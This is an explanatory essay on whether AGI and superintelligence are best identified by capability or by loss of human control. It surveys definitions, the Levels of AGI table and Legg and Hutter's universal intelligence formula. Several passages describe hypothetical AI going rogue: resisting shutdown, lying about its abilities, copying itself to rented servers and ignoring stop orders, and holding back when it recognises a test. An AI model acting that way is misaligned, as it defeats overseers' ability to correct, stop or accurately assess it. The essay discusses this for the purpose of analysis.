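# Identifying AGI and superintelligence by capability or by loss of human control

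## What AGI, superintelligence and loss of control mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, as opposed to physical ones. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers and futurists brought both terms into use, and they now appear in company charters, contracts, government policies and forecasts, so someone eventually has to decide whether a given system qualifies. This is hard because people disagree about which humans to compare it with, on which tasks, and what level of performance to require. Some would prefer to ask whether people can still direct, correct and stop the system.

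After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, for example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test. In October, Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, said AGI was two to three years away, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Huang and Hassabis could disagree about whether AGI has arrived even if they agreed on everything Astra can do.

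Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions, AGI arrived several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates it to the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks today's machines still fall short because a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first.

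In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He compared it with five families of definition and one sceptical position. Only the definitions that count task performance supported the claim. It failed on definitions that rank systems by breadth and depth of ability, on those that borrow from human intelligence testing, and on those that measure how efficiently a system learns something new. He could not settle it under economic definitions because he lacked evidence that the systems were replacing workers, and the sceptical position rejects the yes-or-no question. He chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight for the systems of late 2026. The disagreement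 among the definitions is more lasting because they measure different things.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, points out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that changing the definition of AGI could change how a policy that mentions the term applies. Pei Wang, another researcher in the field, thinks no single regulation can fit all the definitions.

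### Where the terms come from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to learn and reason about all kinds of subjects, and fit for almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. The comparison with the brain now looks dated. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that compares nine definitions, that modern systems perform well without learning in a human-like way. Gubrud did allow, in a longer extract on Stack Exchange, that such systems need not copy the brain's design.

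Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and the field later got the term from Shane Legg. In the early 2000s Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative because narrow AI (AI that performs well only on a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) is real AI too, as he explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg did not know of Gubrud's article, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he heard of the article only some years later. He remembers the term being coined in about 2002 and the book appearing in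 2005, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* gives 2001 and 2007.

Some researchers adopted the new name partly out of dissatisfaction with their field. Mitchell recalls that they felt it had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, at which IBM's Deep Blue had just beaten Garry Kasparov, and wanted to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as a slight on everyone else's research. Goertzel also had reservations, mainly about the word "general", because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

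In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) presented the term as a name for a body of work that had lacked one. They described AGI as able to solve varied problems in varied contexts, able to learn to solve problems unknown when it was created, and having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control".

The best-known company definition also includes autonomy. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Nobody can tell whether that condition has been met without deciding what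 the definition covers. Morris and colleagues see an advantage in the economic wording because economic value can be measured, but they also think it leaves a gap, since some things that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price.

Both definitions combine two requirements. The first is ability, either to solve many kinds of problem or to outperform people at work. The second is autonomy, which bears on human control because it concerns how much the system does without people. Neither text makes clear what autonomy means. If it means finishing a job without step-by-step instructions, it is one more ability. If it means choosing which jobs to do, people have given up some control over the system. People who judge by ability and people who judge by control can therefore each find some support in the standard definitions,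 and the two criteria have been mixed together almost since the term came into use.

The same people have also defined AGI without mentioning autonomy. According to Morris and colleagues, Legg and Goertzel popularised a simpler description of AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In April 2024, another page of OpenAI's website, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". When Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, restated its mission in *Our principles* in April 2026, he used the term without defining it (Altman, 2026).

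Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. He left open whether it would be conscious and what it would be made of (one computer, a network, even cultured brain tissue). He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than one human brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation.

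Jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* quotes a later wording of Bostrom's, which describes machines that "greatly exceed the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This version omits the comparison with "the best human brains", though "greatly" still requires performance far above an ordinary person's. Both versions define superintelligence by performance alone, so a system that met either definition would still be a superintelligence if it did exactly what its owners told it.

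Agüera y Arcas complains to Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious. Morris and colleagues deliberately leave consciousness out of their definition because they want to define AGI by what a system accomplishes, and because there is no scientific consensus on how to detect consciousness in a machine.

### Human control and its loss

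Human control means that the people responsible for a system can direct, correct, restrict and stop it. They may include its developer, the firm that runs it and, in some cases, a public authority.

Suppose the owner of a small company lets an AI agent, a program that takes actions on its own, handle the supplier invoices. She directs the agent when she tells it which suppliers to pay first and it does so. She corrects it when she notices that it has paid a bill twice, explains how to treat duplicates, and finds the following week that it is still following her instructions. She can correct it only if she can find out what it did. She restricts it by giving it one bank account with a monthly limit and no access to the staff files. She stops it when she switches it off and it stays off.

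These abilities can fail separately. If an agent makes so many payments a day that nobody can check them, its owner may still be able to switch it off but can hardly correct it. If she has dismissed everyone who knew how to pay the suppliers, the off switch still works, but using it would halt the business. Whether she still has control then depends on whether "ability" means that the switch works or that she could accept the consequences of using it.

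As a first definition, loss of control is a state in which a system keeps running and the people responsible for it cannot regain direction of it, correct what it does, confine it or shut it down. This seems to cover both an agent that ignores its owner for ten minutes and one that nobody can ever shut down. Definitions differ on how long the loss must last and how widespread it must be.

A system can run on its own without being out of control. A washing machine completes its cycle unattended, but its owner can still switch it off. Loss of control also does not require much intelligence. A computer virus that copies itself from machine to machine may be a very simple program, yet its author often cannot recall it. Conversely, a laboratory could in principle keep a very capable system under tight control. Unlike capability, control depends on the people, passwords, switches and procedures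 around the system as well as on the system itself, so the same software can be under control in one firm and out of control in another.

### Distinctions that affect both criteria

A propensity is what a person or system tends to do, as distinct from a capability, which is what it is able to do. If a car can reach 200 kilometres an hour but its owner never drives above the speed limit, the top speed is a capability and the owner's habit of keeping to the limit is a propensity. Burnell and colleagues list among an AI system's propensities its willingness to take risks, its usual ways of solving problems and how far it is aligned with human values. Their scheme for measuring AGI covers cognitive abilities and leaves propensities out, but they call the study of propensities critical for decisions about deployment.

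A single success can show that an AI system is able to get round a restriction, but it is little evidence of how often the system would try. Estimating that requires observing the system over many ordinary tasks, preferably without signs that it is being tested.

A judge also has to decide whether to assess the model alone or the whole system. The model is the trained program at the core, and the harness is the software around it that provides tools, memory and a way to act. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its inner workings, the parts may be hard to separate, and a test of the bare model would not represent what people use. They admit that, awkwardly, the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures.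 A test of historical dates no longer measures memory if the system looks them up online. At a minimum, Burnell and colleagues recommend giving the human comparison group the same tools.

The harness can greatly affect a model's score. The AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Each score therefore measures the model and harness together. The harness also matters for control, since a model can move money if it has access to a bank account but not if it can only return text to a screen.

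Morris and colleagues would judge AI by its potential rather than its deployment. A system should qualify once it has shown that it can perform the required tasks at the required level, even if nobody has put it to work. For example, they prefer a definition that requires AI to be capable of replacing a certain share of workers to one that requires it to have already replaced them. A system could meet the first definition in a laboratory, while law, public attitudes and safety concerns may all keep a capable system out of use and so prevent it from meeting the second.

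Burnell and colleagues say that anyone who deploys a system in a particular setting must also test it on the work it will do there. A test may show that a system could escape its restrictions even though no such system has escaped.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which could refer to what systems are able to do or to what they do once employers use them. Morris and colleagues think that the appeal to economic value implies deployment. If they are right, a system able to do most paid work better than people would not be AGI while the company that owned it kept it in the laboratory.

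## Choosing whether to judge by ability or by loss of control

Even if a system did not count as AGI while it stayed in the laboratory, its owner would want to know what it could do, and people outside would want to know whether the owner could switch it off. Testing its abilities would answer only the first question, since a system that can do most paid work may or may not stop when told.

Ability is a better definition of AGI and superintelligence than loss of control, mainly because people can check a system's ability before anything goes wrong. Whether people can control the system matters more once they have to decide what to let it do.

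### The case for judging by ability

Morris and colleagues favour a definition based on what a system can do. This kind of definition is fairly easy to apply because an examiner can give the system a set of tasks and compare its results with people's, without settling whether it understands anything or finding out how its owner uses it.

The examiner can also do this before release, while the developer can still delay the system, retrain it or limit who gets it. Morris and colleagues lean towards also testing dangerous abilities, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment that keeps the system's actions from reaching the outside world). But they worry that publishing such tests could help malicious people train systems for those skills.

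Ability is also easier to compare than control. If two systems attempt the same tasks with the same tools, anyone can compare their scores, and the scores should still hold when another firm installs the same model and harness. Control, however, depends heavily on each firm's staff and procedures.

Critics can also publicly disprove a claim of ability. Morris and colleagues point out that to show a system falls short of a given level, a critic need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. People's abilities are uneven too, so how many such failures to tolerate is a matter of judgement, but both sides can inspect the particular tasks they are arguing about.

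### The case for judging by control

Many people who fear advanced AI fear a system that they cannot stop, and an ability score is only indirect evidence of whether they can stop it. A system that outperforms every chemist and lawyer may be welcome if it stops when told, but a much weaker system is alarming if it places a hospital's drug orders and nobody can stop it.

Another complaint is that people never stop arguing over labels based on ability. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Anthony Aguirre objects that there is no such thing as "human level". People vary enormously in their ability at any given kind of mental work, and an AI will probably be far better than them at some kinds and worse at others. People can therefore argue that a system does or doesn't qualify by choosing which tasks to emphasise.

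The term "superintelligence" has a similar problem. Bostrom's definition covers practically every field, but some people now use the word for systems that beat most programmers at certain coding tasks and fail at others. By that standard, a 1950s computer was superintelligent at arithmetic. Using the word this loosely would weaken any rule that relies on it.

Negotiators on autonomous weapons have had similar trouble saying where automation ends and autonomy begins. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini see the idea of meaningful human control as a way around this problem, because governments can discuss what kinds and levels of control people should keep over any weapon without first agreeing on which weapons are autonomous. They also think the idea has a "constructive ambiguity" that may help bring opposing governments together.

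This precedent only partly supports a control criterion for AGI. The weapons negotiators could set the definition aside, but someone who must decide whether a contract's AGI clause has taken effect needs a clear definition.

There is a further argument for control, which is that a system's effect on the world depends heavily on what it has access to. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, writes an agent's power to affect the world as

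IKC + KC + C

where I is its intelligence, K its relevant knowledge and C its "control", each on a scale from 0 to 1. Confusingly, "control" here means the agent's own power to act, which comes from its permissions, tools and physical access. C appears in every term, so an agent with no access has no effect, however clever it is. With perfect intelligence and knowledge but a C of only 0.1, an agent scores 0.3. An ignorant and stupid one with a C of 0.5 scores 0.5. Luuk built the formula to satisfy a few plausible assumptions and did not fit it to data, so the exact scores mean little. The underlying point is hard to dispute, since a crude script that operates a dam's floodgates can do more damage than a brilliant model that only prints text.

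Luuk also simulated agents that looked for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. The more intelligent an agent was, the more often it went straight to the best hypothesis available. In a fast digital setting, an agent that did so 90% of the time finished 8.6 times as quickly as one that did so 10% of the time. When some steps needed slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as quickly. This doesn't show that permissions and checkpoints would contain a clever system, because every simulated agent had to wait for authorisation, however intelligent it was. The simulation excluded the failure that people worry about most, in which a system talks or hacks its way past the controls.

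### What people would have to judge

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (*ARCHES*, 2020) defines control as people's ability to retain or regain control of a situation involving an AI system, especially when they can no longer understand or instruct the system in the usual way. Control in this sense is mainly a fallback, such as pulling the plug, so a system that misbehaves for an hour but shuts down when someone unplugs it was under control the whole time.

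According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), such a fallback works only if people have enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping the activity. They do not have to approve every action, because limited permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed procedures can provide much of the control.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, go further and define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Suppose a delivery company's AI sends every lorry to the most profitable customers, as its owner wants, and a remote town runs short of food. The company still controls the AI, but the town has lost some control over its food supply, even though no AI has taken charge. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control in this sense to systems far below superintelligence,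 and have long been able to.

Chin and colleagues' definition focuses on what people ultimately care about. It works less well for labelling an AI system, because it describes the situation of the people affected, and something other than AI, such as a flood, could leave a town just as hungry. Chin and colleagues also stress that control is relative, since one group may keep control that another has lost. Anyone who judges a system by loss of control therefore has to specify whose control, and over what.

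### Three readings of the control criterion

A definition of AGI or superintelligence as a system that escapes human control could require that people have actually lost control of it, that it could defeat their control if it tried, or that no effective means of controlling it exists. The same system can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

#### People have in fact lost control

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. It might resist shutdown, lie about its abilities, escape from the computers meant to hold it or gather resources without permission. Carlsmith treats loss of control as the extreme case, in which AIs go rogue so widely, and people and better-behaved AIs fail so badly to correct it, that rogue AIs become the dominant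 actors on the planet. They would not have to work together, and might well be fighting one another. If they controlled only part of civilisation, he would not count it as a full loss of control.

In Carlsmith's account, whether an AI has gone rogue depends largely on what humans intended. An AI general that invades a neighbouring country on a dictator's orders has not gone rogue, but it has if it refuses to give the army back when he asks for it. Carlsmith also excludes power that people hand over voluntarily, so a society could entrust its companies and courts to AIs without losing control in his sense, even if the results were bad. But he expects such transfers to make later rogue behaviour more effective, since an AI that does most of a laboratory's security work can more easily sabotage it.

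Carlsmith defines superintelligence by cognitive ability and does not offer rogue AIs dominating the planet as a test for it. It would be a poor test because, by the time it was met, officials could no longer do anything useful with the label. A lower bar, such as an owner being unable to stop one system for a day, would give an earlier answer, but still only after something had gone wrong.

Whether humans actually lose control of a system depends partly on how competent its controllers are, so two copies of the same model could get different labels if only one firm left a password exposed. It usually also depends on what the system tends to do, so one that could easily escape but never tries to would not qualify as AGI or superintelligence.

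#### The system could defeat control if it tried

If we judge a system by whether it could escape human control if it tried, its propensity to try does not matter. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a corrigible superintelligence, meaning one that accepts correction and shutdown, as an agent that accepts constraints it could overcome. Such an agent would meet this version of the loss-of-control criterion even though humans had not lost control.

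This version can also be applied before control is lost, because testers can set up a mock escape in a safe environment. But they have to get the system to try its hardest, which is difficult if it recognises the test and holds back.

A label based on loss of control would still depend on the controllers, however. AI safety researchers raised this point when they debated a proposal to reserve the phrase "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI far smarter than humanity as a whole. The proposer had noticed people using "superintelligence" for weaker and weaker systems. He thought it better to coin an awkward phrase that nobody would use casually than to defend a popular word. One participant saw no reason to give up the original word so quickly. Another objected that an AI might overwhelm people without being overwhelmingly intelligent, because the outcome also depends on the defences it meets.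 Someone else suggested "takeover-capable AI", which describes the danger without specifying how intelligent the system is.

The proposer regarded the dependence on defences as an advantage. People can avoid being overwhelmed either by not building such an AI or by making civilisation more robust, and his phrase covers both. This is reasonable when planning how to reduce the danger, but awkward in a definition, because a laboratory could then change a system's label by improving its own security.

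A regulator could keep the label from changing from one firm to the next by specifying a standard set of defences, much as testers rate a safe by how many minutes it withstands certain tools. But the regulator would then be measuring how well the system defeats those defences, which is an ability. So once this version of the control criterion is precise enough to use, it is an ability test for one especially dangerous skill.

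Even that test could miss an AI that fails every attempt to escape but could design a successor that would succeed. In the same debate, a participant distinguished AIs that people cannot control from AIs that could build uncontrollable ones. People can deal with the second kind differently, because they can still refuse it the computing power it would need.

#### No effective means of control exists

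*On Controllability of AI* (2020) claims that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. If that is right, every superintelligence is uncontrollable in the long run, and an examiner can conclude this without waiting for one to escape or inspecting a particular firm's safeguards. But the examiner would still have to identify a superintelligence by its ability, so loss of control would be a prediction about it rather than a way to identify it. The claim also rules out only permanent control, so a laboratory might still keep control for decades.

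*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) draws on computability theory, the study of which problems a computer program can solve in principle. Impossibility results in that field usually show that no single method works on every possible program. They leave open whether engineers could contain a particular system they had designed to be contained.

A lot also depends on what counts as a means of control. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* summarises Bostrom's list of methods. Some limit what the system can do, for example by confining it, running it on inferior hardware or shutting it down when it becomes dangerous. Others shape what it tries to do, for example by teaching it to stay within certain bounds. If training a system to obey counts as a means of control, a reliably obedient superintelligence is controllable, so whether a superintelligence can be controlled depends on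 its propensities. If only outside restraints count, the same system is uncontrollable once it could break them, even though it obeys. Carlsmith expects both kinds of method to play a part.

Existing means of control can fail for much more ordinary reasons. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks (restoring an earlier state) might not work on AI agents, some of which take consequential and irreversible actions. For example, switching off an agent that has published a trade secret does not make the secret private again.

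Such cases show that particular tools fail for particular actions. To show that no effective means exists, someone would have to rule out methods nobody has thought of yet. A regulator could almost never certify that, and a new control technique might prove the certification wrong a year later. The label would no longer depend on one firm's competence, but it would still depend on the best control methods anyone had.

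### Adding autonomy to ability

Aguirre tries to define AGI in a way that captures the danger before people lose control. In the *Executive summary* of Keep the Future Human, he describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI would match or exceed the best people on all three. He thinks the combination poses the greatest danger, and that people can govern systems that lack one of the properties much as they govern other powerful technologies.

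AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins better than leading scientists do, but it does nothing else. A chatbot may discuss almost anything and still need a person to check its work. Aguirre would hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. He would treat more limited and controllable systems, including what he calls "Tool AI", more leniently. The proposal is practical because a developer can assess all three properties before release and has an obvious way to avoid the heaviest liability.

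Aguirre also makes a stronger claim, that superhuman general AI would be "inherently uncontrollable" because people could neither understand nor predict it. This does not quite follow. Anyone can close a top chess program, even though nobody can predict its moves. The chess program has no goal of staying on, but a superhuman agent might. Control then depends on whether the system would resist and whether it would succeed. If people cannot understand or predict the system, they will find it harder to be confident about either, which is a good reason for caution but does not show that control is impossible.

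People can keep a good deal of control over an autonomous system. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice about how people use a system, with six levels that run from no AI, through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to fully autonomous agent. More ability makes the higher levels feasible, but designers and users can still choose a lower one. A laboratory could build an AGI and use it only as a consultant that answers when asked. Morris and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues that high automation can go with high human control. Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, similarly denies that superintelligent, fully autonomous agents would necessarily act against human interests.

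High autonomy does not amount to loss of control. In a driverless metro, for example, the control room can still stop every train. The comparison is weaker for a very capable agent, which, unlike a train, can have plans that a stop would interrupt. Carlsmith worries that power is useful for so many goals that a wide variety of advanced agents might have reasons to seek it and to resist being shut down. Salim believes safe superintelligence is feasible but does not show how to build it. Whether people could keep control of a highly autonomous superintelligence remains an open question.

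### When ability and control come apart

The table below gives one case for each combination of ability and control. "Human level" means able to match people across most cognitive tasks.

| | People can direct, correct, restrict and stop it | People cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Below human level | A chess program that beats every player, does nothing else and closes when its owner closes it | A simple computer worm that spreads from machine to machine and that nobody can recall |
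| Human level or above | A laboratory's system that does any office job as well as a specialist, keeps to its permissions and stops when told | An equally able system that has copied itself to rented servers, earns the rent by working online and ignores orders to stop |

The worm may contain little more than instructions to find a computer with a certain flaw, copy itself there and repeat. It cannot hold a conversation or make a plan. Its author has no way to send a command to the copies, and thousands of strangers would have to clean their own machines to get rid of them. Each stranger may be able to regain control of one computer, but nobody controls the worm as a whole. Carlsmith would not call it rogue if its author meant it to spread, and in any case it does not dominate the planet. But on the plainer definition, which sets no minimum scale or duration, the people responsible for the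 worm have lost control of it.

Loss of control is therefore not sufficient for AGI, because the worm is out of human control but is not AGI. A defender of the control criterion could reply that it only ever applied to intelligent systems, but this reply excludes the worm by adding an ability requirement.

Loss of control is not necessary for AGI either. The laboratory's obedient system can do everything that its runaway counterpart can. If AGI required loss of control, the obedient system would become AGI on the day it first kept running after being told to stop, without having learned anything new. Until then, it would not count as AGI even if workers had already lost their jobs to it. Carlsmith hopes for superintelligent systems that safely help people, which would be impossible by definition if superintelligence required loss of control.

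Human-level ability does not guarantee that people will lose control. Employers routinely direct people who are cleverer than they are. The comparison is imperfect, because employees need their wages, fear the law and cannot copy themselves, but it shows that being cleverer does not by itself make someone impossible to direct. It is less clear whether people could keep control of a superintelligence. If *On Controllability of AI* is right, a superintelligence would obey people only temporarily, if at all, so building one would eventually lead to a loss of control. Even then, an observer could not infer superintelligence from a loss of control, because people can also lose control of simple software such as a computer worm.

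A more capable system is more likely to escape human control, because it can find more ways around restrictions and its work is harder for the people in charge to check. A high ability score is therefore a good reason to examine the controls before release. Weak systems need this examination too, since one with the wrong permissions can also escape control. Lawmakers who care about both ability and loss of control would do better to write two rules than to define "AGI" to cover both. One rule would impose duties on any developer whose system passes a stated level of ability. The other would require every operator, whatever the system's score, to show that someone can stop the system.

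## Deciding whether a system is general or narrow

A rule that applies above a stated level of ability has to specify which abilities count. AlphaFold's skill with proteins, for example, does not make it AGI. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to decide how many kinds of task a system must handle to count as general.

There is no natural boundary between narrow and general systems. Breadth comes in degrees, and how broad a system looks depends on which tasks an examiner counts and how well the system must do them. People can still draw a line, but they have to choose where, as they do when they set the age of adulthood.

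### Two columns or five levels

Morris and colleagues define a system's generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. Their Levels of AGI table puts performance in the rows and generality in two columns. From level 2 upwards, the percentiles are relative to adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people fluent in English. The table's examples date from 2023, and their placings are approximate.

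| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Gemini |
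| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None in 2023 |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None in 2023 (this would be superintelligence) |

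Morris and colleagues place AlphaFold at the highest level of the narrow column in their table, but the ChatGPT of 2023 only at level 1 of the general column. By their measure, a system can beat every person at one task without getting any closer to AGI. They are also replying to people such as Agüera y Arcas, who think language models were already AGI because of their range. Morris and colleagues agree that range is essential but also require reliability, so a model that attempts mathematics and often gets it wrong is not yet general enough for them.

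The narrow and general columns are harder to tell apart than the rows, because a "set of tasks" can grow. AlphaZero, which plays the board games chess, Go and shogi, is in the narrow column. If its developers added poker, then tax returns, then legal advice, it would eventually belong in the general column, but Morris and colleagues don't state at what point. They put language models in both columns, as Competent Narrow AI for short essays and simple code, and as Emerging AGI for their work as a whole.

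Morris and colleagues deliberately leave the boundary between general and narrow systems open. They do not supply a list of tasks, because they think people from many organisations and disciplines should help to choose it. They also hesitate to fix the share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high but short of 100%. Yet for practical purposes they would accept as general a system that passes "the majority" of a future benchmark, including new tasks that the testers add. A majority could be 51%, so two examiners could both follow the paper and reach different verdicts on the same system.

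Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes "in degrees rather than as a binary property". They want to forecast an agent's impact, and for that they need to know how narrow or general it is. Above a null level for systems that cannot do anything, they propose five levels:

1. **Single speciality.** The agent masters one task, such as one game, and cannot transfer the skill even to closely related tasks.
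2. **Task domain mastery.** It masters a group of similar tasks, such as board games.
3. **Multiple task domain mastery.** It succeeds in domains that call on different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity.
4. **Majority task domain mastery.** It succeeds in most domains of human cognitive work.
5. **Fully general.** It can do every human cognitive task in every domain.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at level 1 for generality. AlphaZero would presumably reach level 2 because it plays three games. The single column for narrow systems doesn't show this difference.

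A finer scale still has boundaries, though, and level 4 depends on how the examiners count domains. Suppose a system reaches level 4 by succeeding in 11 of 20 domains, a majority, and music is one of the nine in which it fails. If the examiners split music into composition, harmony and criticism, and the system fails at all three, it now succeeds in only half of the 22 domains and drops to level 3, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

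The five levels also do not specify performance percentiles, so it is unclear whether a system that writes mediocre poems and passable contracts has succeeded in both domains. An examiner could combine the two schemes by recording a system's breadth at each level of performance. A chatbot might reach level 4 for breadth when compared with unskilled people but only level 2 when compared with experts.

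### A formula for general intelligence

Both scales rely on a list of human tasks. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to do without one. They condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this into a formula.

In their framework, the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent acts again. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent notices and changes its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this framework, because whoever designs the environment decides what earns a reward.

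An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

with one term in the sum for every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have these meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, which determines how likely each observation and reward is at each step.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
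- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
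- Σ (sigma) means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the total.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent should follow Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A more complicated rule, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, fits the same four numbers but gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter's formula likewise rewards agents, on average, for preferring the simple rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, however, because equal weights on infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total.

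The formula gives narrow systems low scores. Deep Blue earns a high reward in the chess environment, but the rules of chess take many bits to describe, so the formula gives that environment little weight, and Deep Blue does badly almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions have earned reward after each observation and repeats the best one 90% of the time. That program would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it ranks higher because it can learn a little in a great many environments.

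Legg and Hutter's scale runs from an agent that acts at random to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score. No point on the scale separates narrow systems from general ones. Legg and Hutter do not know where a person would fall on it. They suspect people might not score far above some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses.

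Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also be a test. They note that mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no pattern, even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. Four years later, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) still described building a practical test from the definition as "not straightforward".

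The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem, because it can change which agent scores higher. Legg and Hutter say the choice hardly matters, since switching machines changes each environment's complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between them. But the weights are powers of two, so a change of 10 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a thousand. Suppose one agent does well only in a maze and another only in a card game. If the maze takes 10 bits to describe and the card game takes 20, the maze specialist gets a far higher score. On a reference machine whose built-in instructions suit card games, the lengths could be reversed, and the card player would win.

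Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that such reversals can be extreme. They choose the reference machine so that most of the weight goes to one environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, however silly, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The sensible course is therefore to keep following the policy. This lets them bring any policy that a computer could carry out as close as they like to the maximum score, and push AIXI, the ideal agent on the original machine, as close as they like to the minimum. Because the measure, which Hutter co-invented, depends on this arbitrary choice of machine, they conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

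A bad choice of reference machine does less harm when a program only has to predict what comes next. The program makes a limited number of extra mistakes, because it sees the right answer after each prediction and can adjust. An agent that has to act may never learn that it was wrong to avoid an action, because it never tries the action.

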